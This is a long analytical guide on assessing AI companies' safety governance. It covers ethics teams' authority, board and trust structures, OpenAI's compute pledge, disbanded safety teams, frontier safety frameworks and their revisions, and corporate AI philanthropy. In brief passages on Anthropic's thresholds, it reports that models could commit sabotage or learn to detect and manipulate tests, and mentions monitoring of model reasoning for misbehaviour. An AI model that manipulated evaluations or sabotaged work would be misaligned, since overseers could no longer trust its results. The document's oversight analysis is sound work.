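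Ali and colleagues found that product managers controlled the time and money. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when a serious change would mean missing the deadline. One of the four researchers worked at Google. This may have improved their understanding of the industry, but it also means the study was not fully independent of it.

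*Minimum Viable Ethics* gives the most detail about authority. It draws on interviews conducted between February and July 2023 with 26 people at eight technology companies. The interviewees had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measurement demands little of a product team, while a fix may delay the launch or remove a feature. One applied scientist, brought in before a major launch, recalled being told that there were three months left and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The scientist's employer had well-defined guidelines and release procedures, so an assessor can't assume that people who work within such a process have the authority to act on what they find.

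The same scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs, but the product team saw them as an important selling point. The product team kept the disputed function and accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

Some interviewees thought product managers should have the final say. The applied scientist, though frustrated by the compromises, argued that someone also has to consider whether a model is useful and affordable. This is a reasonable defence of giving reviewers only an advisory role, but a company that does so should not present their work as a safeguard that can stop a dangerous product.

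*Minimum Viable Ethics* reports that ethics staff had more power in negotiations at companies with formal review procedures, although they still did not own the product. In the most developed programmes, products had to pass several checkpoints, and named people approved each stage. Senior leaders read the documentation closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked. Reviewers could require essential fixes before release and schedule less urgent ones for later versions.

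Legal risk was the strongest argument staff had. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of executive disagreement. Staff also succeeded by presenting ethical problems as quality defects or likely public-relations crises. Concerns that fitted none of these descriptions rarely led to action, which is what the paper's title means by "minimum viable ethics". One product manager saw "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if neglecting it carried no legal risk and doing it seriously hurt the product. Legal requirements could also crowd out other work. For example, one team that had worked on explaining AI decisions to users moved to handling compliance.

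Researchers who study corporate privacy disagree about whether regulation makes internal experts more powerful. Rakova and colleagues cite Bamberger and Mulligan, who found that broad, ambiguous rules led companies to rely on their privacy professionals' judgement, which gave those professionals more autonomy. *Minimum Viable Ethics* cites Waldman, who argues that vague rules let companies define compliance for themselves, so paperwork replaces protection. Either could happen with AI. Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while redesigning its Standard, which may have strengthened its reviewers or just given them more paperwork.

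The interviews for all three studies took place before the EU adopted its AI Act. The studies also relied on volunteers, and the two later ones don't name the companies, so an assessor can use them to decide what to ask a company but not to judge it. Smith and colleagues' 2025 survey is more encouraging, since people whose employers had AI policies reported far more testing. But its findings on testing don't show who could stop a launch when a test went badly.

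### Boards, foundations and trusts

Some decisions are too important to leave to staff whom the chief executive can dismiss. At most companies, the next level of authority is the board of directors, which usually only monitors AI safety work. Microsoft's responsible-AI leaders report to a board committee on environmental, social and public policy, which gives directors "visibility into progress". OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual structures that are meant to give more control to people without a financial stake.

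At OpenAI, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the operating company. The Foundation held about 26% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025, but its control comes from a special right to appoint and remove the company's directors, regardless of its shareholding. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require additional safeguards and halt the release of a model. Two state attorneys general supported this power through conditions they attached to the restructuring. The committee's power is much stronger than anything Microsoft or Google describes, because it can stop a specific product and does not answer to the chief executive.

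The committee's independence depends on the Foundation's board, to which it belongs. When the restructuring took effect, every member of that board was also a director of the company, except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Most of the people who would have to support the committee in a serious dispute therefore also had duties to the business.

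OpenAI's history shows that staff and investors can effectively overrule a board, even without the legal right to do so. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

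Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works more indirectly. When Anthropic described it in 2023, the Trust had five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it had the right to elect a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trustees' main power is to choose directors and replace those who neglect safety, not to approve individual models. A trustee who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the launch could easily happen first.

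A sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, under what Anthropic calls a failsafe. This protects the company if the trustees behave badly, but it also lets investors who act together override them. An assessor should find out how large the supermajority must be, who holds the voting shares and how many current directors the Trust chose.

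### People, budgets and computing power

According to Microsoft's 2024 report, more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full-time. The 2026 report gives no such figure and mostly counts training instead. It reports that 99% of employees have completed a business conduct course that covers responsible AI, and that more than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on the risks of agents. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the blog post announcing the report, also mentions training for thousands of engineers and product managers. The training may well improve products, but these figures don't show how many people have time to examine a product before launch.

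Headcount affects how much time reviewers can spend on each case. If 50 full-time reviewers handled 2,500 cases a year, each would have about a week per case, while ten reviewers would have about a day. These staff numbers are invented, but an assessor who obtained the real one could do the same calculation.

Headcounts should be read with care because companies decide whom to include. A company may count a champion who spends an hour a week on responsible AI the same as a full-time tester. Of the 26 people interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics*, five worked on AI ethics as contractors or volunteers. One company had laid off a senior full-time specialist, and an interviewee was informally asked to continue some of the work as a volunteer.

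Ethics teams may also lack their own money. Ali and colleagues describe staff asking product teams to pay for new datasets or for relabelling old ones, which gives the team under review some control over how thorough the review can be. Ethics teams can also lack access to the product. In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, one interviewee explained that product teams had not provided a test connection that matched the released product, so the ethics staff had to write programs to collect its outputs from outside.

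Safety researchers at the companies that build the largest models also need computing power. They have to run these models many times, and sometimes train them, on the same scarce chips that other teams use to develop new products and serve paying customers. Even excellent safety researchers may achieve little if other teams always get the chips first.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. In a rare public promise about computing power, it said it would dedicate 20% of what it had "secured to date" to this work over four years.

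The promise included a number but left several things open. "Secured to date" seems to mean what OpenAI had obtained by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the pledge was for 20, which would be only 4% of the company's total if it later grew to 500. OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread the amount over the four years. It might have provided five units a year, or very little until the last year. It didn't promise to publish accounts either, so outsiders had no way to check.

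Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. That month, *Fortune* cited about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the matter, who said that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly rejected its requests for more chips. Their account fits Leike's public statement. Giving the team little compute early on did not by itself break a four-year promise. The rejected requests are harder to explain, because they suggest that the team could have used more.

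That summer, Altman described the commitment differently, writing that OpenAI would allocate at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This could be a larger commitment if it applied to all of OpenAI's growing resources. It is also easier to meet, because "safety efforts" might include routine work that a company selling a chatbot would need anyway, such as filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT. The original commitment was for research on a problem with no immediate commercial value.

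The public evidence suggests that the original team did not get what the announcement led people to expect, but it does not show how much computing power OpenAI gave to safety as a whole. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, how much it had given to safety each year, and what it counted as safety.

### When a company dissolves a team

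Companies have broken up several prominent teams, including Superalignment. They nearly always say that the work will continue in other groups.

Microsoft had an Ethics and Society team that helped designers and engineers apply its principles. According to the newsletter *Platformer*, the team had about 30 members in 2020. In October 2022, a reorganisation moved most of them to other groups and left about seven. A vice president, John Montgomery, told those who remained that the work was moving closer to product teams. He also said that Kevin Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. In March 2023, Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team. It kept the Office of Responsible AI and said that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI there and in product groups over the previous six years.

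In September 2022, Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people and said the work would continue in issue-specific teams. In November 2023, it broke up its Responsible AI team too. Most members moved to its generative AI product group, and Meta said they would keep supporting responsible development across the company. *Business Insider* had earlier reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before it could act on its ideas. If so, breaking it up may have removed less protection than one would think from the headlines.

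Meta later changed its review process as well. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its privacy and social risk assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. As with Microsoft's questionnaire, the review's reliability depends largely on who checks the answers.

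OpenAI moved its Superalignment team's research to other groups, under John Schulman, one of the company's founders, who left for Anthropic three months later. In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful AI. In February 2026, it disbanded a small Mission Alignment team, moved its members to other jobs and called the change routine. OpenAI still publishes alignment research, including work on monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

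Companies have a good reason to spread this work across product groups. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff did better when a product team involved them at the design stage, and a specialist who sits with the engineers will hear about a design sooner than one in a separate department. But that specialist may report to the manager whose launch is at risk. Company announcements seldom include the details needed to tell whether a change strengthens or weakens a programme.

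| Question to ask | Suggests integration | Suggests removal |
|---|---|---|
| What do the former members do now? | Most have the same duties in a product group | Many have left or moved to ordinary product work |
| Who took over the team's powers? | A named person can still delay a launch | Nobody outside the product group can |
| Who decides the specialists' pay and promotion? | Someone not responsible for the launch | The manager of the product they review |
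| What happened to the money and computing power? | Separate funds, at least as large as before | Specialists must ask the product team |
| Who deals with problems that affect several products? | A central office with its own staff | Each group, if it chooses to |
| Has the team's published work continued? | Similar research and assessments still appear | They stop, or only announcements appear |

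If the team never had the power to delay a launch, the second question becomes whether anyone did. Asking these questions again a year later also helps, because a company can move people into new jobs and then cut those jobs in the next round of layoffs. At Microsoft, the reorganisation of October 2022 looked like integration for most of the Ethics and Society team, and still does for those who kept similar duties elsewhere. The seven who stayed on the team lost their jobs within five months.

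## Reading a frontier safety framework and its revisions

Companies write frontier safety frameworks to settle some decisions about severe risks before they face pressure to release a particular model. The core of a framework is a conditional rule. If a model becomes able to do a specified dangerous thing, the company must have a specified safeguard in place. Under the pause commitment, the company stops developing or releasing the model until that safeguard is in place.

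METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

### How the if-then rule works

Suppose a company worries that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It needs a test, such as comparing how far novices get with a laboratory task with and without the model. It also needs a threshold, the result at which it will treat the model as dangerous. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company must show that its safeguards meet a stated standard, perhaps that skilled testers can't get past its filters in a fixed number of hours. If they can, the company holds the model back and improves the filters.

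In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, argue that both the danger and the safeguard need measurable thresholds. They also want a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and an explanation of why a safeguard that meets its standard would keep the remaining risk acceptable. Without that explanation, a company could follow its rule exactly and still release a dangerous model, an example of means–ends decoupling.

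### Anthropic's current policy, clause by clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the current version in early December. It sets four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic gives its own plan and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | How Anthropic qualifies it |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as the present ones, including filters, access controls and bug bounties | "Specifics may change", and it can't guarantee success against attackers who adapt |
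| A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend the same protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat | It recommends much stronger security to the industry without promising it |
| A model with wide access could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Describe the model's abilities, the monitoring and the risk in its Risk Reports | Models may learn to detect and manipulate tests |
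| AI automates or dramatically speeds up research, for now AI research only | Log and analyse critical development work, and improve security, alignment testing and red-teaming | It "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of such advanced AI |

None of the four plans includes a pause. For the sabotage threshold, the plan consists entirely of reporting.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally see the Risk Report only after these two have approved it. Both bodies must also approve it if Anthropic's case depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that rivals' models already create much of the danger. This gives the Trust a more direct check than its power to choose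 directors. But Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so it can release a model between them.

The promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will delay in two situations:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
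- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case for its safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay. In any other situation, it says it "would strongly consider pausing", but no outsider could show that it had failed to consider this.

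Both promises to delay require good evidence about other companies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack such evidence, in which case neither promise clearly applies.

### What happened when Anthropic met a threshold

Anthropic defines the threshold for automated AI research in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that AI progress doubles, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means that two years' progress happens in one, so a measure of AI development that normally grows ninefold each year would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

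*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US securities regulator in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Under the policy, its plans for logging, security and testing should now be in progress or complete, but it doesn't have to stop anything unless one of the two situations in the appendix applies. The first probably doesn't apply, given that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

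It is also unclear which other duties now apply. An outside review is compulsory if a model is highly capable and Anthropic has redacted important parts of the Risk Report that covers it. But the day before the filing, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's general progress. Outsiders still can't tell whether Anthropic thinks it has a highly capable model or only expects to have one.

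Anthropic had already let METR examine a private version of its August report, although Anthropic had not then concluded that any model had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR used the private figures to calculate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of two. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so. This review is much better evidence than a company's own statement, and it shows that whether a model has crossed a threshold can depend on the threshold's exact wording.

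Anthropic has also completed one of its plans for this threshold. In February 2026, it set a goal that by 1 January 2027 it would be able to find ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it achieved this on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but the goal was specific and had a deadline.

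### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% to 100% and published all 780 scores with their reasons and relevant quotations. A company earned less for writing that it "may consider" an action than for promising to take it.

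Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, got 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, and Microsoft and Amazon 18% each. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

The researchers also combined the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all these best practices would score 54%, three times the median. At least one developer had already made each of these promises, which helps answer the claim that stronger promises are impractical.

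| Area | Median | Combined best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without any scientific advance. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, while Anthropic scored 75%. Companies would find it harder to improve their risk analysis by copying each other, since even the best practices combined score only 39%. No company scored above 10% for having a process to find kinds of risk not yet listed.

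Stelling and colleagues warn that they scored written commitments, not practice. A careful company may score badly if its framework is brief, and a company that promises a lot may score well even if it is careless. xAI, for instance, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which companies usually report them. The scores also don't measure whether the promised processes are any good, so a company can earn credit for a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

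This focus on wording explains why Meta finished slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers companies' other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI disclosed a possible conflict of interest, because it had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

Anthropic's 34% score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, so it does not apply to the current policy. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported an earlier set of ratings that SaferAI published in July 2025. The researchers say they keep their method fixed so that readers can follow each company's changes, but readers can do this only if someone scores each new version.

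### How to compare two versions

An assessor can compare versions of a framework without inside access. The first step is to save a dated copy of each version, along with any announcement or changelog, since companies can replace or remove web pages. Anthropic makes this easier by keeping old versions of its policy online, with copies marked up to show the changes.

Marked-up copies are less helpful after a complete rewrite, because almost every line has changed. It's better to list every duty in the old version and look for its equivalent in the new one. The assessor then records whether the company kept, strengthened, softened or deleted each duty, and checks whether any missing duty has moved to another document. Small changes in wording matter, such as "will" becoming "may" or "aim to".

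The last step is to find the company's reason for each change. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and noted that this makes it hard for outsiders to tell sensible adaptation from lower standards. The table applies the method to some of Anthropic's changes.

| Duty | Earlier version | Later version | Effect | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
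| Holding back dangerous models | 2.2: no training or release without adequate safeguards | 3.0: a promise to delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Weaker | Pausing alone could make the world less safe |
| Internal criticism of Risk Reports | 3.0: "separate internal reviewers" | 3.4: internal feedback, with no mention of separate reviewers | Weaker | None specific; the changelog calls the changes mostly clarifications |
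| Staff access to unredacted reports | 3.0: all staff with regular clearance | 3.4: at least 200 employees | Weaker | Some information is too sensitive to share widely as the company grows |
| Choosing outside reviewers | 3.0: consult the Trust | 3.4: obtain the Trust's approval | Stronger | None |
| Redactions in public reports | 3.0: no duty to disclose them | 3.4: disclose each one and aim to justify it briefly | Stronger | None, though the previous report already did this |

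Some revisions make a framework stronger in one way and weaker in another. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a well-supported team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.4 broadens the threshold to include weapons with effects only comparable to COVID-19, but narrows it by requiring that the model be able to replace a world-leading specialist through the whole process. Anthropic says the new definition better tracks the threat it is concerned about. An assessor would need a biosecurity expert to judge whether more or fewer models would now cross the threshold.

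It also helps to check what a company was about to release when it changed a rule. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards, ASL-3, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. About a week later, it applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reasonably argued that, for the weapons threat in question, criminals were more likely to trick the model than to steal it, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it.

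### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

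In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) moved the strictest safeguards into its recommendations for the industry, with the explanation that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The rule, which used to depend only on Anthropic's own models and safeguards, now also depends on what other companies do. The changelog entry for this revision is two sentences and a link to the announcement, so an assessor who saved only the changelog would miss the reasons.

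People disagree about how firm the old promise was. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describes it as a commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee defending the change, says the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. The employee accepted, however, that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it couldn't go back on the promise ("binding ourselves to the mast").

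One reader replied to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had made this comparison to them more than a dozen times and had told them to hold the company to the policy. If so, outsiders had good reason to rely on a promise that the text allowed Anthropic to withdraw. When a framework first comes out, an assessor should check whether it lets the company withdraw its promises, and should give little weight to informal assurances that go beyond the text.

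### Changes at other developers

Other developers had made their promises depend on competitors' actions before Anthropic did. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

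Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, described pausing release or development, or taking other precautions, if a model approached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025, the company added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Meta's 2025 framework promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, but it covered only "net new" outcomes, which people couldn't already bring about with existing tools. A test like this can weaken over time even if its wording stays the same. If existing tools include rivals' models, then once one company releases a model with a dangerous capability, the same capability in another company's model is no longer new. Anthropic avoids this in its threshold for new weapons by comparing its models with a world that has only the AI of 2023.

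xAI's case is simpler. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of its hacking ability. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds for that reason, but it removed them at a very convenient time.

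More recently, OpenAI has been revising its framework while applying it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical threshold for hacking. The company expanded its monitoring, which added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach this threshold, which required stronger safeguards.

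The threshold evidently affected what OpenAI did, and the company had good reason to update rules it wrote before such a model existed. But a company that rewrites its framework while a model is crossing the thresholds could also fit the new rules to the model. An assessor judging whether OpenAI kept its promise on Astra should use the version of the framework in force when Astra crossed the threshold.

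OpenAI may be about to strengthen its rules for training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, argued that developers "should" have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a formal practice, so the requirement was not yet a commitment.

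### The argument over pausing alone

Anthropic defends conditional promises mainly by arguing that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops and others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The careful company also loses access to the most advanced models for safety research, and probably some of its influence over policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he also argues that developers need to slow down.

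Anthropic also argues that its rules have to change as evidence comes in. Its changelog lists several early rules that worked badly. Testing models every three months, for instance, left staff less time to improve the tests, so the company changed the interval to six months in 2024. It now thinks nobody can list in advance the exact safeguards that much more capable models will need. This is a good reason to change a test or a safeguard, but a much weaker reason to drop the pause, because a company can promise to stop until it has a convincing case for safety without yet knowing what that case will contain.

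Critics reply that if conditional promises let each company relax its rules when a rival does, one careless release can lead all of them to lower their standards. Stelling and colleagues warn of this "collective weakening" because several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors. The blogger thezvi also reported, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such promises by AI companies worthless.

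Both sides have a point, and much depends on how long a pause would last. A company that stopped for years would probably fall behind and lose its influence, as Anthropic fears. But in November 2026, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. According to Lotz, he called the delay voluntary and "very substantial" for a company in a close race. So a leading developer can manage a short pause on its own, and could presumably promise one in advance.

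Conditional promises could even raise standards if companies could check each other's safeguards, because each would know that the others would match its restraint. Anthropic hopes for this, but its wording makes a delay hard to trigger. It has to delay only if it has clear evidence that no rival is close, or strong evidence that all the relevant rivals are careful. It could reverse the burden of proof by promising to delay unless it has clear evidence that a less careful rival is about to catch up. It would still have an exception for a dangerous race, but could use it only after publishing its evidence.

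## Establishing what a public-good lab, grant or partnership offers

Frontier safety frameworks limit what a company does with its own models. Public-good programmes promise to give something to other people, so an assessor has to find out what those people actually receive. An announcement of $5 million for charities may mean cash, free use of the company's data centres or the time of a few engineers, and only cash will pay a charity's staff. For any lab, grant or partnership, it is worth establishing:

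- whether the company gives cash, staff time, software or cloud credits, which are prepaid use of its own computers
- how long the support lasts
- who chose the problem
- who owns the data and code
- who maintains the tool after the support ends
- whether the partner has to use the donor's products, or would struggle to stop using them

Outsiders can usually answer most of these questions by reading the signed agreement. Companies seldom publish them, but a former partner may be willing to share one, and freedom-of-information law may require a public university or city to release its copy.

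### Microsoft's AI for Good Lab

Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, founded in 2018, lends partners data scientists and computing power, usually for a particular project. It has six branches, which pair Microsoft staff with local researchers and organisations. The lab's projects include detecting deforestation in the Amazon from daily satellite images, predicting malnutrition in Kenya, and mapping the Kakuma refugee camp with help from residents.

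Disaster damage mapping shows what a partner gets. In March 2023, a tornado destroyed much of Rolling Fork, a small town in Mississippi, and the American Red Cross needed to know quickly which buildings were damaged. *Rapid Building Damage Assessment Workflow*, a paper the lab wrote that year, describes their joint work. The lab trained a new model for this storm because a model trained on past disasters may do badly on a new one, where the buildings, damage and images differ. People marked damaged and intact buildings on part of a satellite image, and the model learned from these examples to label the rest. The team then combined the model's output with building outlines to estimate the damage to each building. The process took less than two hours per image, and the Red Cross got a map it could use while the response was still under way.

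The Red Cross clearly had a use for this map, so Microsoft was addressing a real need. Ownership is less clear, because the satellite company normally owns the images and may restrict their reuse, while the labels, the trained model and the finished map could each belong to someone else.

A damage map is out of date within weeks, but the ability to make new ones has to be maintained, because the next disaster will need new images, new labels and another round of training. Microsoft has published code for this kind of assessment and now offers governments and humanitarian organisations a damage-assessment system called HASTE. An agency with its own analysts could run the code itself. An agency without them would depend on Microsoft's staff, even if it never bought anything from the company, because it would have to ask the lab for another map and the lab could refuse.

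Upkeep matters more for projects that leave equipment behind. The lab's SPARROW project monitors wildlife in remote places with solar-powered cameras and sensors, and someone will have to travel there to repair them. A proper handover would specify who makes the repairs and who pays for the trips. Microsoft's page on the lab describes its projects but gives no terms for partners, so a charity considering an offer should ask for the terms in writing.

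### Grants and cloud credits

Companies also support projects run by others. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab ran a $5 million call for proposals in the company's home state of Washington, offering Azure cloud credits and help from its scientists.

Credits cost the donor less than their face value. Microsoft counts them at the price a customer would pay, which includes Microsoft's profit margin, and some of the computers might otherwise have stood idle. If each dollar of credit cost the company 40 cents to provide (an invented figure, since cloud companies don't publish the real one), the whole programme would cost it $2 million. Credits may also be worth less than face value to the recipient, who might have chosen a cheaper supplier or spent the money on something else.

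Microsoft had revenue of about $282 billion in its 2025 financial year, or $5 million roughly every nine minutes. The programme is weak evidence of commitment because the company gave up so little to run it. The comparison doesn't show how much good the grants did.

Microsoft's LINGUA initiative funds open datasets for languages with little digital text. Anyone may use the data, including Microsoft's competitors, which partly settles the question of ownership. Microsoft may use it too, and better data would help the company sell products in those languages. Some communities don't want outside companies to profit freely from their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, keeps control of its speech recordings through its own licence to prevent this.

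Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, tends to combine several kinds of help. For its AI Impact Challenge, announced in 2018, it chose 20 organisations from more than 2,600 applicants. They shared $25 million in grants and received coaching from Google's AI specialists and cloud computing credits. Through a separate fellowship programme, Google employees work full-time for a charity for up to six months at no charge.

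Six months of skilled engineering can give a charity a useful tool, but it can't keep the charity running afterwards. In 2024, Google.org offered fellows to Benefits Data Trust, a Philadelphia charity that helped people claim public benefits. The charity closed that summer, so it couldn't maintain anything the fellows might have built.

OpenAI, the company, makes similar mixed offers, which are easy to confuse with the OpenAI Foundation's separate giving. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $10 Million to Lenfest AI Program*, reports that the company's package for local newsrooms is $5 million in direct funding and "up to" $5 million in software credits. If the newsrooms used only $1 million of the credits, OpenAI would have given $6 million and still kept its promise.

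The same caution applies to much larger pledges. In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help US essential services defend against cyberattacks. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), the offer consists of AI tools, training and technical aid. The tools may be very useful to a hospital or water company, but if OpenAI values its own products at list price, the pledge could cost it far less than $1 billion.

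### What happens when credits run out

Suppose a charity receives $100,000 in credits that expire after a year, and its new tool costs $4,000 a month to run. It uses $48,000 of the credits and loses the other $52,000. From the thirteenth month, it has to pay the $48,000 a year itself for as long as it keeps the tool.

Leaving the donor's cloud may be expensive by then, because the charity has stored its data there, its staff know the donor's systems, and its programmers may have used features that no other cloud offers. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all announced in 2024 that they would waive data-transfer fees for customers who leave their clouds entirely. But someone still has to rewrite and retest the software, and small charities rarely have a programmer to spare.

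Credits are still useful for one-off work, such as training a model or analysing an old archive. Before accepting them for a service that people will rely on for years, a charity should find out the monthly cost at full price and have someone test whether the tool runs outside the donor's platform.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation can give on a different scale because it owns part of OpenAI, which it also controls. It started 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year, after the company's restructuring, its shares and rights to shares were worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). This made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025.

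Nearly all of that $41 million came from the first round of the People-First AI Fund, which gave $40.5 million to 208 community groups in December 2025, an average of about $195,000 each. About 3,000 groups had applied. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reports that applicants needed an annual budget between $500,000 and $10 million, and that outside advisers reviewed the applications before the Foundation's board made the final decisions. The recipients could spend the money however they chose.

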